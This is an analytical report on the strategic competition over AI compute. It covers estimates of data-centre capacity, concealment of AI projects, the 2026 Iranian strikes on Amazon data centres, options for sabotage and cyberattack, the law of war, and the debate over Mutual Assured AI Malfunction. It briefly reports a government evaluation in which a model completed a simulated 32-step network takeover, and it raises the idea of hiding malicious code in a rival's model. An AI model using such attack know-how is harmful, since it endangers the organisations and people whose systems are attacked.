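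Cottier and Bye estimate from the cooling that four buildings could support 286 megawatts. This roughly fits the capacities that Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports for the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). The table gives a lower figure because one building was not yet running and the others were probably not full.

The estimate of Horinger's compute is much less certain, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that on 6 November, when Epoch revised its view of which chips were inside Wuhu, another Huawei site, it cut the site's estimated compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. The estimated power fell by only 1 per cent.

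Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data centre regions broadly and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That is good evidence against a Chinese equivalent of Colossus 2 in those regions, but the finding may soon be out of date. According to Everlyn and colleagues, Chinese builders routinely finish 100-megawatt facilities in under a year. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia that should reach 800 megawatts by the end of 2027. Its two customers are internet companies that the developer has not named.

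### What the buildings do not show

Even a rival that knows a site's power to the nearest megawatt may not know who is using the site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and Epoch warns that a site may run many jobs for several customers at once.

A rival also cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, because the buildings and cooling look the same. Training usually makes thousands of chips work in step, while customer demand rises and falls through the day. Occasional photographs would not show this difference, but minute-by-minute measurements of power use might.

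Rivals also cannot see what a finished model can do unless the company releases it and they can test it themselves. The weights are even harder to track. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Satellite images can show where a company might have trained a model, but not where the copies are now.

Governments can also recruit employees, intercept messages and break into company networks, so what Epoch learns from public sources is the least a rival government could learn. But a spy's report is harder to check than a photograph, and a government that relies on such a report may be confident in a false conclusion.

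### Civilian and military AI

In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart and both are deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. To check what a system was for, inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and patterns of use, and these could reveal military weaknesses and industrial secrets.

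Military use is harder to detect with AI than it was with aircraft factories between the world wars. Finished bombers are visible on an airfield, but switching chips from commercial work to an attack changes nothing a rival can see from outside. Vaynman and Volpe therefore want states and companies to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, which is a matter for verification agreements.

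Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same collection, is more hopeful about observation. She thinks the most dangerous period is the long uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that tracking compute and energy use could let states show restraint without intrusive inspections. Such tracking would work for a promise not to build or run large clusters, but it would do little to reassure a rival about software. Kreps points out that code, unlike missiles, can be copied and concealed.

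### Why megawatts are a weakening guide

In the table, Abilene has about a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more compute, because its chips provide more compute per megawatt. Chips also improve over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record compute has doubled every seven. At these rates, compute per megawatt at the leading site doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by 2028 the compute at that site will rise four and a half times while its power rises by two-thirds.

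Better algorithms make a site's power use a poorer guide to its capability, because developers learn to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the same hardware could do after two years what would have taken eight times as much hardware at the start. If chips also did twice as much computing per megawatt, a 100-megawatt site in 2028 could match a 1,600-megawatt site of 2026. The equivalent would be about 660 megawatts at the slowest rate in the range and 5,600 at the fastest.

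These figures may overstate what small projects can do. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the gain from algorithms over the same period came from methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. The rates are also historical and may not continue.

Power is still a reasonable way to compare two countries at a given time, if the observer adjusts for differences in their chips and both countries use similar methods. A megawatt at Horinger supports only about 40 per cent as much compute as one at Colossus 2, so counting megawatts alone would overstate China's compute. Power is a poor predictor of when either country will build a model with a particular dangerous ability, because the power needed can fall. A government that decided in 2026 that 1,000 megawatts was the danger point might find two years later that a much smaller site was enough to build such a model.

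### Could a government hide a large project?

Hiding a site as large as Colossus 2 would be difficult, since the builders would have to conceal its construction, power supply and heat. Epoch's analysts have found sites without being told where they were, although the companies were not trying very hard to hide them. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, the analysts came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, and they found Amazon buildings in Mississippi by recognising the company's usual design.

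It would be easier to disguise an AI site as an ordinary data centre. China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Some designs also give analysts little to measure. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

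A government could also divide the work among smaller sites. Epoch says data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Suppose a government spreads 1,000 megawatts over 20 sites of 50 megawatts, and a rival has a 20 per cent chance of identifying each one independently. The rival would find four on average, with a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one but almost no chance of finding them all. It would probably learn that the project existed but badly underestimate its size.

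Training one model at several sites is harder than training it at one, because the chips must keep sharing their adjustments to the weights. If each update is two terabytes and the link between two sites carries a terabit a second, sending an update takes 16 seconds. If the sites did this after every ten-second step of training, they would spend more time communicating than computing. Sending an update only every 100 steps would add less than 2 per cent to the training time, but the copies of the model would drift apart between updates.

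Researchers have made progress on dispersed training. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a small language model on eight separate groups of chips that exchanged 500 times less data than usual, with no loss of quality. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites so that they could train models together, but these sites are enormous and easy to see. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* relays a Chinese claim that a network linking 40 cities achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. The claim is unverified and does not show that anyone has trained a leading model across the network. Dispersed training is clearly possible, but there is much less evidence that a government could use it to build a leading model in secret.

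The supply of chips puts a firmer limit on secrecy. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's Ascend 910C chip at 0.76 of an H100. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.9 million 910Cs, more than twice the 907,000 that Epoch AI believes Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Huawei's output also depends on scarce high-speed memory. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as China will make in 2028, its output that year would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Another data centre the size of Horinger would be much easier to hide, since it would need only about a ninth of the 910Cs sold by the end of March.

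Counting Huawei's chips doesn't show how much computing power Chinese companies have, because they also use chips from other sources. Epoch thinks Wuhu contains about 84,000 Nvidia H20 chips. Everlyn and colleagues say that Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers, so some of China's AI work runs in buildings that an observer would attribute to someone else.

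A government that fears attack has good reason to hide or disperse its projects. The RAND analyst Karl Mueller, also writing in the 2025 collection, lists concealment and deception among the ways to make an attack less likely to succeed. But a rival that knows it hasn't found every site may suspect the worst, as Washington did with Iraq.

### Compared with mobilisation

Russia's buildup around Ukraine in 2021 and 2022 showed which country was in danger and roughly where the attack would come. The forces could not stay in the field indefinitely, and their final preparations gave some idea of the date. A data centre in Tennessee does not indicate a target, and its owner can run it for years. The most worrying events, such as the start of a training run or a sudden improvement in a model, may not change anything visible from outside.

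The American naval expansion of 1940 is a closer comparison, because it let Japanese planners work out when their fleet would fall far behind. A Chinese planner can use Epoch's projections to make a similar calculation about compute. But nobody knows what military advantage another million chips would bring, whereas Japan's admirals had a fair idea of what a battleship could do. The Chinese planner can therefore estimate when China would fall far behind in compute, but not when the balance of power would shift.

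*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable", so there may never be a clear date for it. CNAS divides the competition into phases, such as one state being on the cusp of AGI and then possessing it, but accepts that these might blur together. It recommends that the United States develop ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models.

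This uncertainty weakens the case for a preemptive strike, since the sight of a data centre does not show a rival that an attack is imminent. Its effect on preventive motives is less clear. A government that cannot tell when the danger will arrive may keep waiting, as governments usually do when the evidence is poor. Or it may treat a visible event, such as the opening of a record-breaking site, as its last chance to act, even though the model it fears might be years away or already finished.

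## What can cyberattack and bombing do to AI data centres?

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Before 2026, people could only guess how well a large data centre would survive an attack.

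### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day before, and Iran was firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to governments, banks and other businesses, said that drones had "directly struck" its two sites in the Emirates and that another had landed near its site in Bahrain. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, the company said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and that firefighting also caused water damage in some places.

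Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate *availability zones*, so that the others can take over if one fails. The drones put two of the Emirates region's three zones out of action at once, which was more than Amazon had planned for, and the Bahrain region lost one. Three large Emirati banks reported disruption, as did the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms and the data company Snowflake. AP describes the disruption as local and limited, unlike earlier software faults at Amazon that had interrupted services around the world.

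Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts US military work there. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iranian state media also said American forces were using AI systems hosted on Amazon's cloud, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Amazon would not comment on the Guards' claim. Sean Gorman, a US air force contractor, said that the US government keeps its sensitive workloads in US-only facilities, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data. Iran may therefore have been wrong about these buildings, even if Amazon does military work elsewhere.

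A second Amazon site in Bahrain suffered damage in April. On 21 July the Guards claimed that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub there, in retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence of the attack. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the outage could not show whether the missiles had hit anything.

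On 15 September Amazon said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). It still could not restore services in Bahrain or parts of the Emirates. It had also exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain before the region went offline, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Amazon was replacing equipment in the Emirates, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* notes that it gave no date for recovery.

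A few drones had thus helped to close major data centres for more than six months. The damage probably doesn't account for all of that time. Fighting continued on and off, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up some building supplies for the Gulf. A company also has little reason to hurry repairs at a site that may be hit again. After a single raid on a country otherwise at peace, the owner might reopen sooner.

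### Threats against larger sites

Iran has also threatened much bigger AI projects. In April its armed forces published a video about Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. This phase should have 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of capacity and cost $30 billion. The video included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters.

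By September, the Emirati authorities were likely to spread the campus over several places, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned, and the first 200 megawatts were due by the end of the year. OpenAI had still not signed its lease at the campus, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The war is an obvious reason to hesitate, though leases of this size can also stall for commercial reasons.

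The threats continued in October, when the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments, funds and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that assist attacks. He promised "coercive action" against any that did, according to the translation in Mehr News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional states against anti-Iran use of AI*. At the end of November Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, threatened US-linked data centres in the Middle East if the United States attacked again. He said this could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century", according to Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*.

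That prediction is hard to believe. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that about six analysts told CNN they expected sustained attacks to seriously harm Gulf economies but not the American one. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites a forecast that the United States will have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030. Investors were also calm about the first attack, after which Amazon's shares rose by about 3 per cent.

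All of this was wartime retaliation against cloud sites. No growth in compute prompted it, and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building a more powerful model, so the attacks were neither preemptive nor preventive. They show what happens to data centres near a war, but they are no evidence that a visible AI buildup leads a rival to strike. Rezaei's threat does suggest that a buildup can matter in another way, by giving Iran something more valuable to threaten. He singled out American companies' unfinished sites because so much money depends on them.

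### Four ways to interfere with an AI project

A government that wanted to hold back a rival's AI project could spy on it, secretly disrupt it, attack its power or supplies, or destroy its buildings. The table compares these options in general terms. The ratings are judgements, because nobody is known to have attacked a leading AI project for this purpose.

| Option | Can the attacker deny it? | How long might the effect last? | Risk of escalation | What is left? |
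|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Usually | Until the stolen knowledge is out of date | Low | Everything |
| Covert disruption | Often, at least at first | Days to months | Low to moderate | Most chips, copied weights, staff, other sites |
| Attack on power or supply | Depends on the method | Days to more than a year | Moderate, or high if civilians lose power | Installed chips, copied weights, staff, other sites |
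| Physical strike | Rarely | Months to years at that site | High | Copied weights, most staff, other sites |

Espionage can narrow the gap without slowing the rival. A government that steals a model's weights gets a working model without paying to train it. In the earlier illustration of preventive war, halving the expected shift in power removed the reason to fight. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and the stolen copy loses value when the rival trains a better one. Theft can also alarm the victim, but states have spied on one another's weapons programmes for decades without going to war over it.

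Covert disruption can pass for ordinary equipment failure, as Stuxnet did at first. This is plausible for large AI clusters because they break down often. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, while training a version of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. But frequent failures also make disruption less effective, because developers who lose machines every day have learned to detect faults and resume work quickly. An attacker would have to do much more damage than ordinary failures do to cause a long delay, and a long delay would make developers look for a cause.

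In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Leaders may be less forgiving than the public if they think the target was vital to national security, and this restraint could disappear if the attack killed people.

Attacks on electricity are less selective. A grid that feeds a data centre may also feed homes and hospitals, which may lack the backup generators that the data centre has. Interfering with the supply of chips or other equipment works more slowly, because it delays the sites a company plans to open next year but not those opening this year. It therefore suits a government worried about a long race better than one that fears a model already in training.

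A physical strike does the most lasting damage to a site, as Amazon found, and is the hardest to deny. Iran openly claimed the attack in March because it wanted its enemies to know who was retaliating, and it was already at war. Most of the largest AI sites are in the United States, so a government that bombed one in peacetime would be starting a war with a nuclear-armed state. Losing a data centre would not affect American missiles and bombers. Osirak was an attractive target partly because its location was well known and retaliation was likely to be limited, but an attack on an American data centre would meet only the first of those conditions.

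### What would survive

The Amazon case gives a rough idea of which losses are permanent. Customers with copies of their data elsewhere lost time and money, while some without copies lost the data. If an AI company keeps a copy of its weights elsewhere, bombing the building where it trained a model will not destroy the model.

Copies also limit the damage to a model still in training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training takes 90 days and an attack destroys the site on day 60. If the company has an up-to-date copy elsewhere and can find a second site that trains models half as fast, the last 30 days of work will take 60, and the model will be a month late. Without a copy, the company would start again at the slower site and finish five months late. The delay would be longer if every other suitable site was busy.

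A country with many sites would lose less than the company that owned the target. Without Colossus 2, the largest American site on Epoch AI's list by compute would be Abilene, which has about 70 per cent as much. At the recent pace of growth, that loss would set back the compute available at the largest single site by a little under four months, although replacing Colossus 2 itself would take much longer.

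Most of the people who know how to build the models would survive too. An attacker could try to kill them, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but there are many AI researchers, and many of them work for competing companies. Their government might then be much more willing to fund the survivors' next project, as Iraq's government was with its nuclear scientists after the attack on Osirak.

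Bombing is therefore most useful before a model has finished training. Once the owner has trained the model and copied its weights, an attacker can reduce how many copies run at once but can hardly get rid of the model. This would give a worried government a reason to act before training ends, though it probably can't tell from outside when that will be.

### Using a way in before it closes

A government with secret access to a rival's network must also decide when to use it. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, it should do so when the present stakes are worth more than the future use it would give up. How much it would give up depends on the access's persistence (its chance of lasting if left unused) and its stealth (its chance of lasting if used).

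Suppose the stakes each month are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and an attack always reveals the access, so stealth is zero. Suppose also that we leave out Axelrod and Iliev's discount on future gains. If persistence is 90 per cent, the best policy is to attack only when the stakes are 5 or 6. The access is then worth about 4.6 on average. Keeping it for another month is worth 90 per cent of this, or about 4.1, which is better than attacking for 4 but worse than attacking for 5.

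Now suppose the owner learns that its rival is about to replace its equipment, so persistence falls to 50 per cent. The access is worth only about 3.6, and keeping it is worth 1.8. The owner should attack whenever the stakes are 2 or more. Its chance of attacking in a given month rises from one in three to five in six, although the rival has done nothing more threatening than before.

| Persistence | Stealth | Lowest stakes at which to attack |
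|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 5 |
| 90% | 50% | 4 |
| 50% | 0% | 2 |
| 20% | 0% | 1 |

The second row shows that stealth also favours earlier use, because an owner who may keep its access after an attack risks less by attacking. Axelrod and Iliev thought the model fitted Stuxnet, whose makers could not count on the flaws it exploited staying unpatched for long.

If an intruder is already inside an AI company's systems, announcing a security overhaul might provoke the sabotage the company wants to prevent, because the intruder may expect to lose access. The company still has reason to close security gaps, but quickly and without notice. The same applies to moving a project to a new site, where the intruder's old access may not work.

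However, the model may overstate the pressure to attack in the case of AI. In the model the stakes vary at random, but a government that expects AI to become more dangerous will expect them to rise. If they are certain to double next month, access with a 60 per cent chance of lasting until then is worth keeping, because 0.6 times 2 is more than 1. Access is also useful for spying, which sabotage may end, so a government that wants to know how far its rival has got may prefer to keep watching. In the example with 50 per cent persistence, if the owner also gained intelligence worth 1 for every month it waited, attacking for stakes of 2 would no longer be worthwhile.

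### What AI adds to cyberattack

AI is making it easier to find such access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2025 that models were completing about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. It estimated that the length of the tasks they could do was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 it thought progress was faster.

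The institute has also built a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. The simulation had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same to a leading AI company with a security team, or cause lasting damage once inside.

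Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. If they do so faster than attackers find new ones, secret access will become rarer but will also not last as long, and Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that governments will then use what they have sooner. The most dangerous period may be when governments still have a stock of old access but expect AI to help their rivals discover it.

### When the law of war allows an attack

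Two bodies of law apply to an attack on a data centre. The first governs when a state may use force. If a government at peace bombed a rival's cluster because of what the rival's AI might later do, it would have great difficulty meeting the usual tests of self-defence. The second, the law of war, governs what the parties may attack once fighting has begun, regardless of which side was justified in going to war.

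The central rule on military targets is in Article 52 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on every state.

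A data centre that runs software for choosing bombing targets would probably meet the first condition even if nearly all its customers were civilians. The attacker must also show that the second condition is met, and cloud computing can make that difficult. If the armed forces could switch their work to another region within minutes, destroying one building might gain the attacker almost nothing. Mehr's commentary on the Gulf attacks is therefore only partly right in claiming that a data centre serving both an economy and military aims loses the immunity of a civilian facility. Amazon's contracts with the US military would not be enough to make its data centres lawful targets, because the rule applies to what a particular site does. If there is doubt about an object that civilians normally use, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

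Even when a data centre is a lawful target, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the data centre held a hospital's records as well as an army's maps, many lawyers would count patients who were likely to die because the records were lost. Lawyers agree less about whether to count people who only lost access to their bank accounts.

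Whether Iran's March attack was lawful depends on what the three sites were doing for American forces, which is not publicly known. Iran would also need a legal basis for using force in the Emirates and Bahrain. Abuwasel writes that private technology "inevitably becomes a legitimate target" once armed forces use part of it, but this describes how states behave better than it describes the law.

Abuwasel's historical example is from 1898, when the United States, at war with Spain, cut a British company's telegraph cables, which carried Spanish official messages. A tribunal decided in 1923 that the United States owed the company no compensation. Abuwasel infers that claims against a state for the Gulf damage are very unlikely to succeed, which leaves insurers, customers and the cloud companies to argue over who pays.

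The rule is harder to apply to a cluster that is training a new model. "Purpose" covers intended future use, so a cluster training a model for an air force could qualify before the model was ready. The case is much weaker for a commercial cluster whose products might one day help an army, because the advantage of destroying it is speculative. The United States takes a broader view than most states and counts some economic objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives. That interpretation would make it easier for Washington to justify bombing a rival's AI industry, and for Iran to justify the kind of attack that Rezaei threatened.

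Cyberattacks in wartime fall under the same rules if they cause physical damage or injury. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules also cover operations that only stop computers from working, and about whether data counts as an object. On the narrowest reading of the rules, an enemy might be allowed to erase the data in a civilian data centre that it could not lawfully bomb.

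## Would a government attack to stop a rival's AI project?

No government is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to hold back a rival. Some writers still expect the threat of such attacks to govern relations between the United States and China. The best-known version of this idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or *MAIM*, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack.

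### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps:

1. A state that was alone in having superintelligence could dominate all the others.
2. Its rivals would see this coming in time to act.
3. They could sabotage the project.
4. Each state, expecting sabotage, would hold back from racing to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to begin with espionage and covert tampering. If that failed, states could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The last step would be bombing, which the researchers think would probably be unnecessary.

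They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems take over all the work of designing better AI systems. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives two reasons to fear it. The state that controlled the process might quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. It might also lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

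In proposing MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage AI projects that frighten them, and recommend that governments make this less dangerous by explaining what they would respond to and how. A reader can accept the prediction without accepting the recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja often call such sabotage preemptive, but most of it would usually be called preventive, because training a model is not an attack.

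### Would superintelligence give one state decisive power?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the gap between the leading state and the rest may never grow that wide. Both work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They describe 2022 to 2025 as a period of steady progress in which China stayed about six months behind the United States. China could also close the gap by stealing a model's weights.

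A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that a short lead could become a large one if research sped up. For example, if automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, a six-month lead would equal five years of human research. The defender also counted the theft of weights as a kind of sabotage, since it reduces the leader's advantage.

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that such a leap would happen. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to validate an AI system's discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products.

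Both sides could be right about different kinds of power. Five years of progress in software might quickly yield better tools for breaking into networks, because anyone with enough chips can copy software immediately. A new missile would still need testing and a production line. Recursive AI improvement is therefore more likely to bring a sudden lead in cyberattack than in conventional forces.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments cannot risk their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". His claim is a good reason to watch a rival closely but a much weaker reason to attack one, because company leaders have an interest in making their products sound important and an attack has its own dangers.

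### Would rivals see it coming in time?

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual. If AI did a tenth of a company's research one year, a third the next and nine-tenths the year after, none of these increases would be an obvious reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" and add that a rival may misjudge how dangerous a model is even when the company develops it openly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise concludes that reliable observation is harder than the case for MAIM assumes.

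Another critic, David Abecassis, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI. He fears that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the threat of sabotage can work only if there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and still interrupt.

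Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would clearly be justified once a rival's project reached a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it turned out to be faster, states could agree on an earlier limit.

This works only if the recursion is neither too fast nor too slow. If it takes days, China may not notice it until it is over. If it takes many years, China can keep up and has less to fear. Delaney makes this point in a later article, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, and thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because no one has observed such a process from beginning to end.

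Satellites would also be little help in detecting a recursion, because it would happen inside a company's computers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spies to detect it instead, because security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". This kind of monitoring is fragile, since a company that discovers a spy has a strong reason to tighten its security.

They are more persuasive when they argue that a threat can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of NATO, which has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down. Russia would still probably be bolder if it were sure that no member would shoot.

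But both sides recognise a blackout or a fighter jet in foreign airspace as hostile. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI model is now considered normal business, whereas firing missiles at a data centre is considered unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but until opinion changes, a government that threatened to attack a rival's AI project would first have to persuade the rival that it regarded a training run as hostile.

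### How much time could sabotage buy?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Even an attack that destroyed most of a country's AI hardware might gain less time than it first appears. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its total doubles every year. An attack destroys 90 units but spares the chip factories and the new sites under construction. After a year, the country has the 10 surviving units and 100 new ones. Without the attack, it would have reached 110 units within two months, so it is about ten months behind. After another year, it has 310 units instead of 400 and is only about four months behind. The delay shrinks because most of the compute the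 country will own in two years had not been built when the attack happened.

An attacker could hold the country back for longer by also disrupting the supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They also argue that large data centres give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and that a company that tried to protect everything would fall behind its competitors. They hope sabotage would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states had agreed on something more stable, but they do not claim it could stop superintelligence for good.

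Delaney describes a way to sabotage an AI project without destroying hardware. China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The US armed forces might be afraid to rely on the model, which would remove much of its military value. But the claim would also alarm Americans, and the model's developer could check its systems or retrain the model.

He also considers nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would damage electronics over a wide area and might set AI back by years. They would also disable hospitals and water supplies, making them an attack on the whole country and a poor example of how states could control AI without a general war.

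### Would the threat make states hold back?

Even if sabotage worked, it might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the paper in the month it came out, in a RAND commentary titled *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They object, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that stopping a project voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Such a state might as well carry on and hope the project survives.

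Suppose that a state would gain 100 by reaching superintelligence undisturbed and nothing by stopping. If successful sabotage would end the project and destroy equipment worth 20, racing would still leave the state better off on average unless sabotage were more than 83 per cent likely to succeed. Nuclear retaliation can deter at a much lower probability because the punishment is so large. If the state would lose 1,900 from retaliation, even a 5 per cent chance of it would cancel out the expected gain.

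Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it protected its projects heavily and refused to negotiate, others would know its intentions were hostile.

The last claim is doubtful, because an AI company also has an innocent reason to protect its systems: criminals want to steal from it. A government that treats good security as proof of aggression recreates the security dilemma.

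The attacker could also face retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If the United States expected China to make that choice, it would not take China's threat of sabotage seriously.

Mazarr quotes the earlier commentary, in which he and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would search for signs that the other was close to success, and might act on a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would carry this danger, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. This does not show that announcing the threat makes the race safer, though they are right that critics sometimes blame the proposal for the race itself. A state that expects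 sabotage at a certain point has a reason to get past that point quickly or to hide its approach. Mazarr expects that a state that reached superintelligence before it was hit could block any later attack.

Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War superpowers avoided fighting each other directly because neither could disarm the other, whereas MAIM requires every state to leave its AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They say their proposal does not rely on retaliation, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

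Iran is an awkward example. It could not threaten the United States with nuclear weapons. The bombing of June 2025 left the attackers less sure where Iran's uranium was, and they attacked again eight months later.

The threat would not always be mutual. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. Such a country would also have less AI development of its own for others to sabotage in return.

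### One attempt to put odds on it

Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China is considering sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

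Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. Each one is a personal judgement. Lowering them all by ten points would give 15 per cent, and raising them all by ten points would give 39 per cent.

His figures also imply a 42 per cent chance that China both fears an American monopoly and acts effectively on that fear, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Some of those cases might end in a war. Someone who trusted these numbers would think that the threat, once carried out, would probably work, but would still have reason to worry about MAIM.

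### What leaders would have to believe

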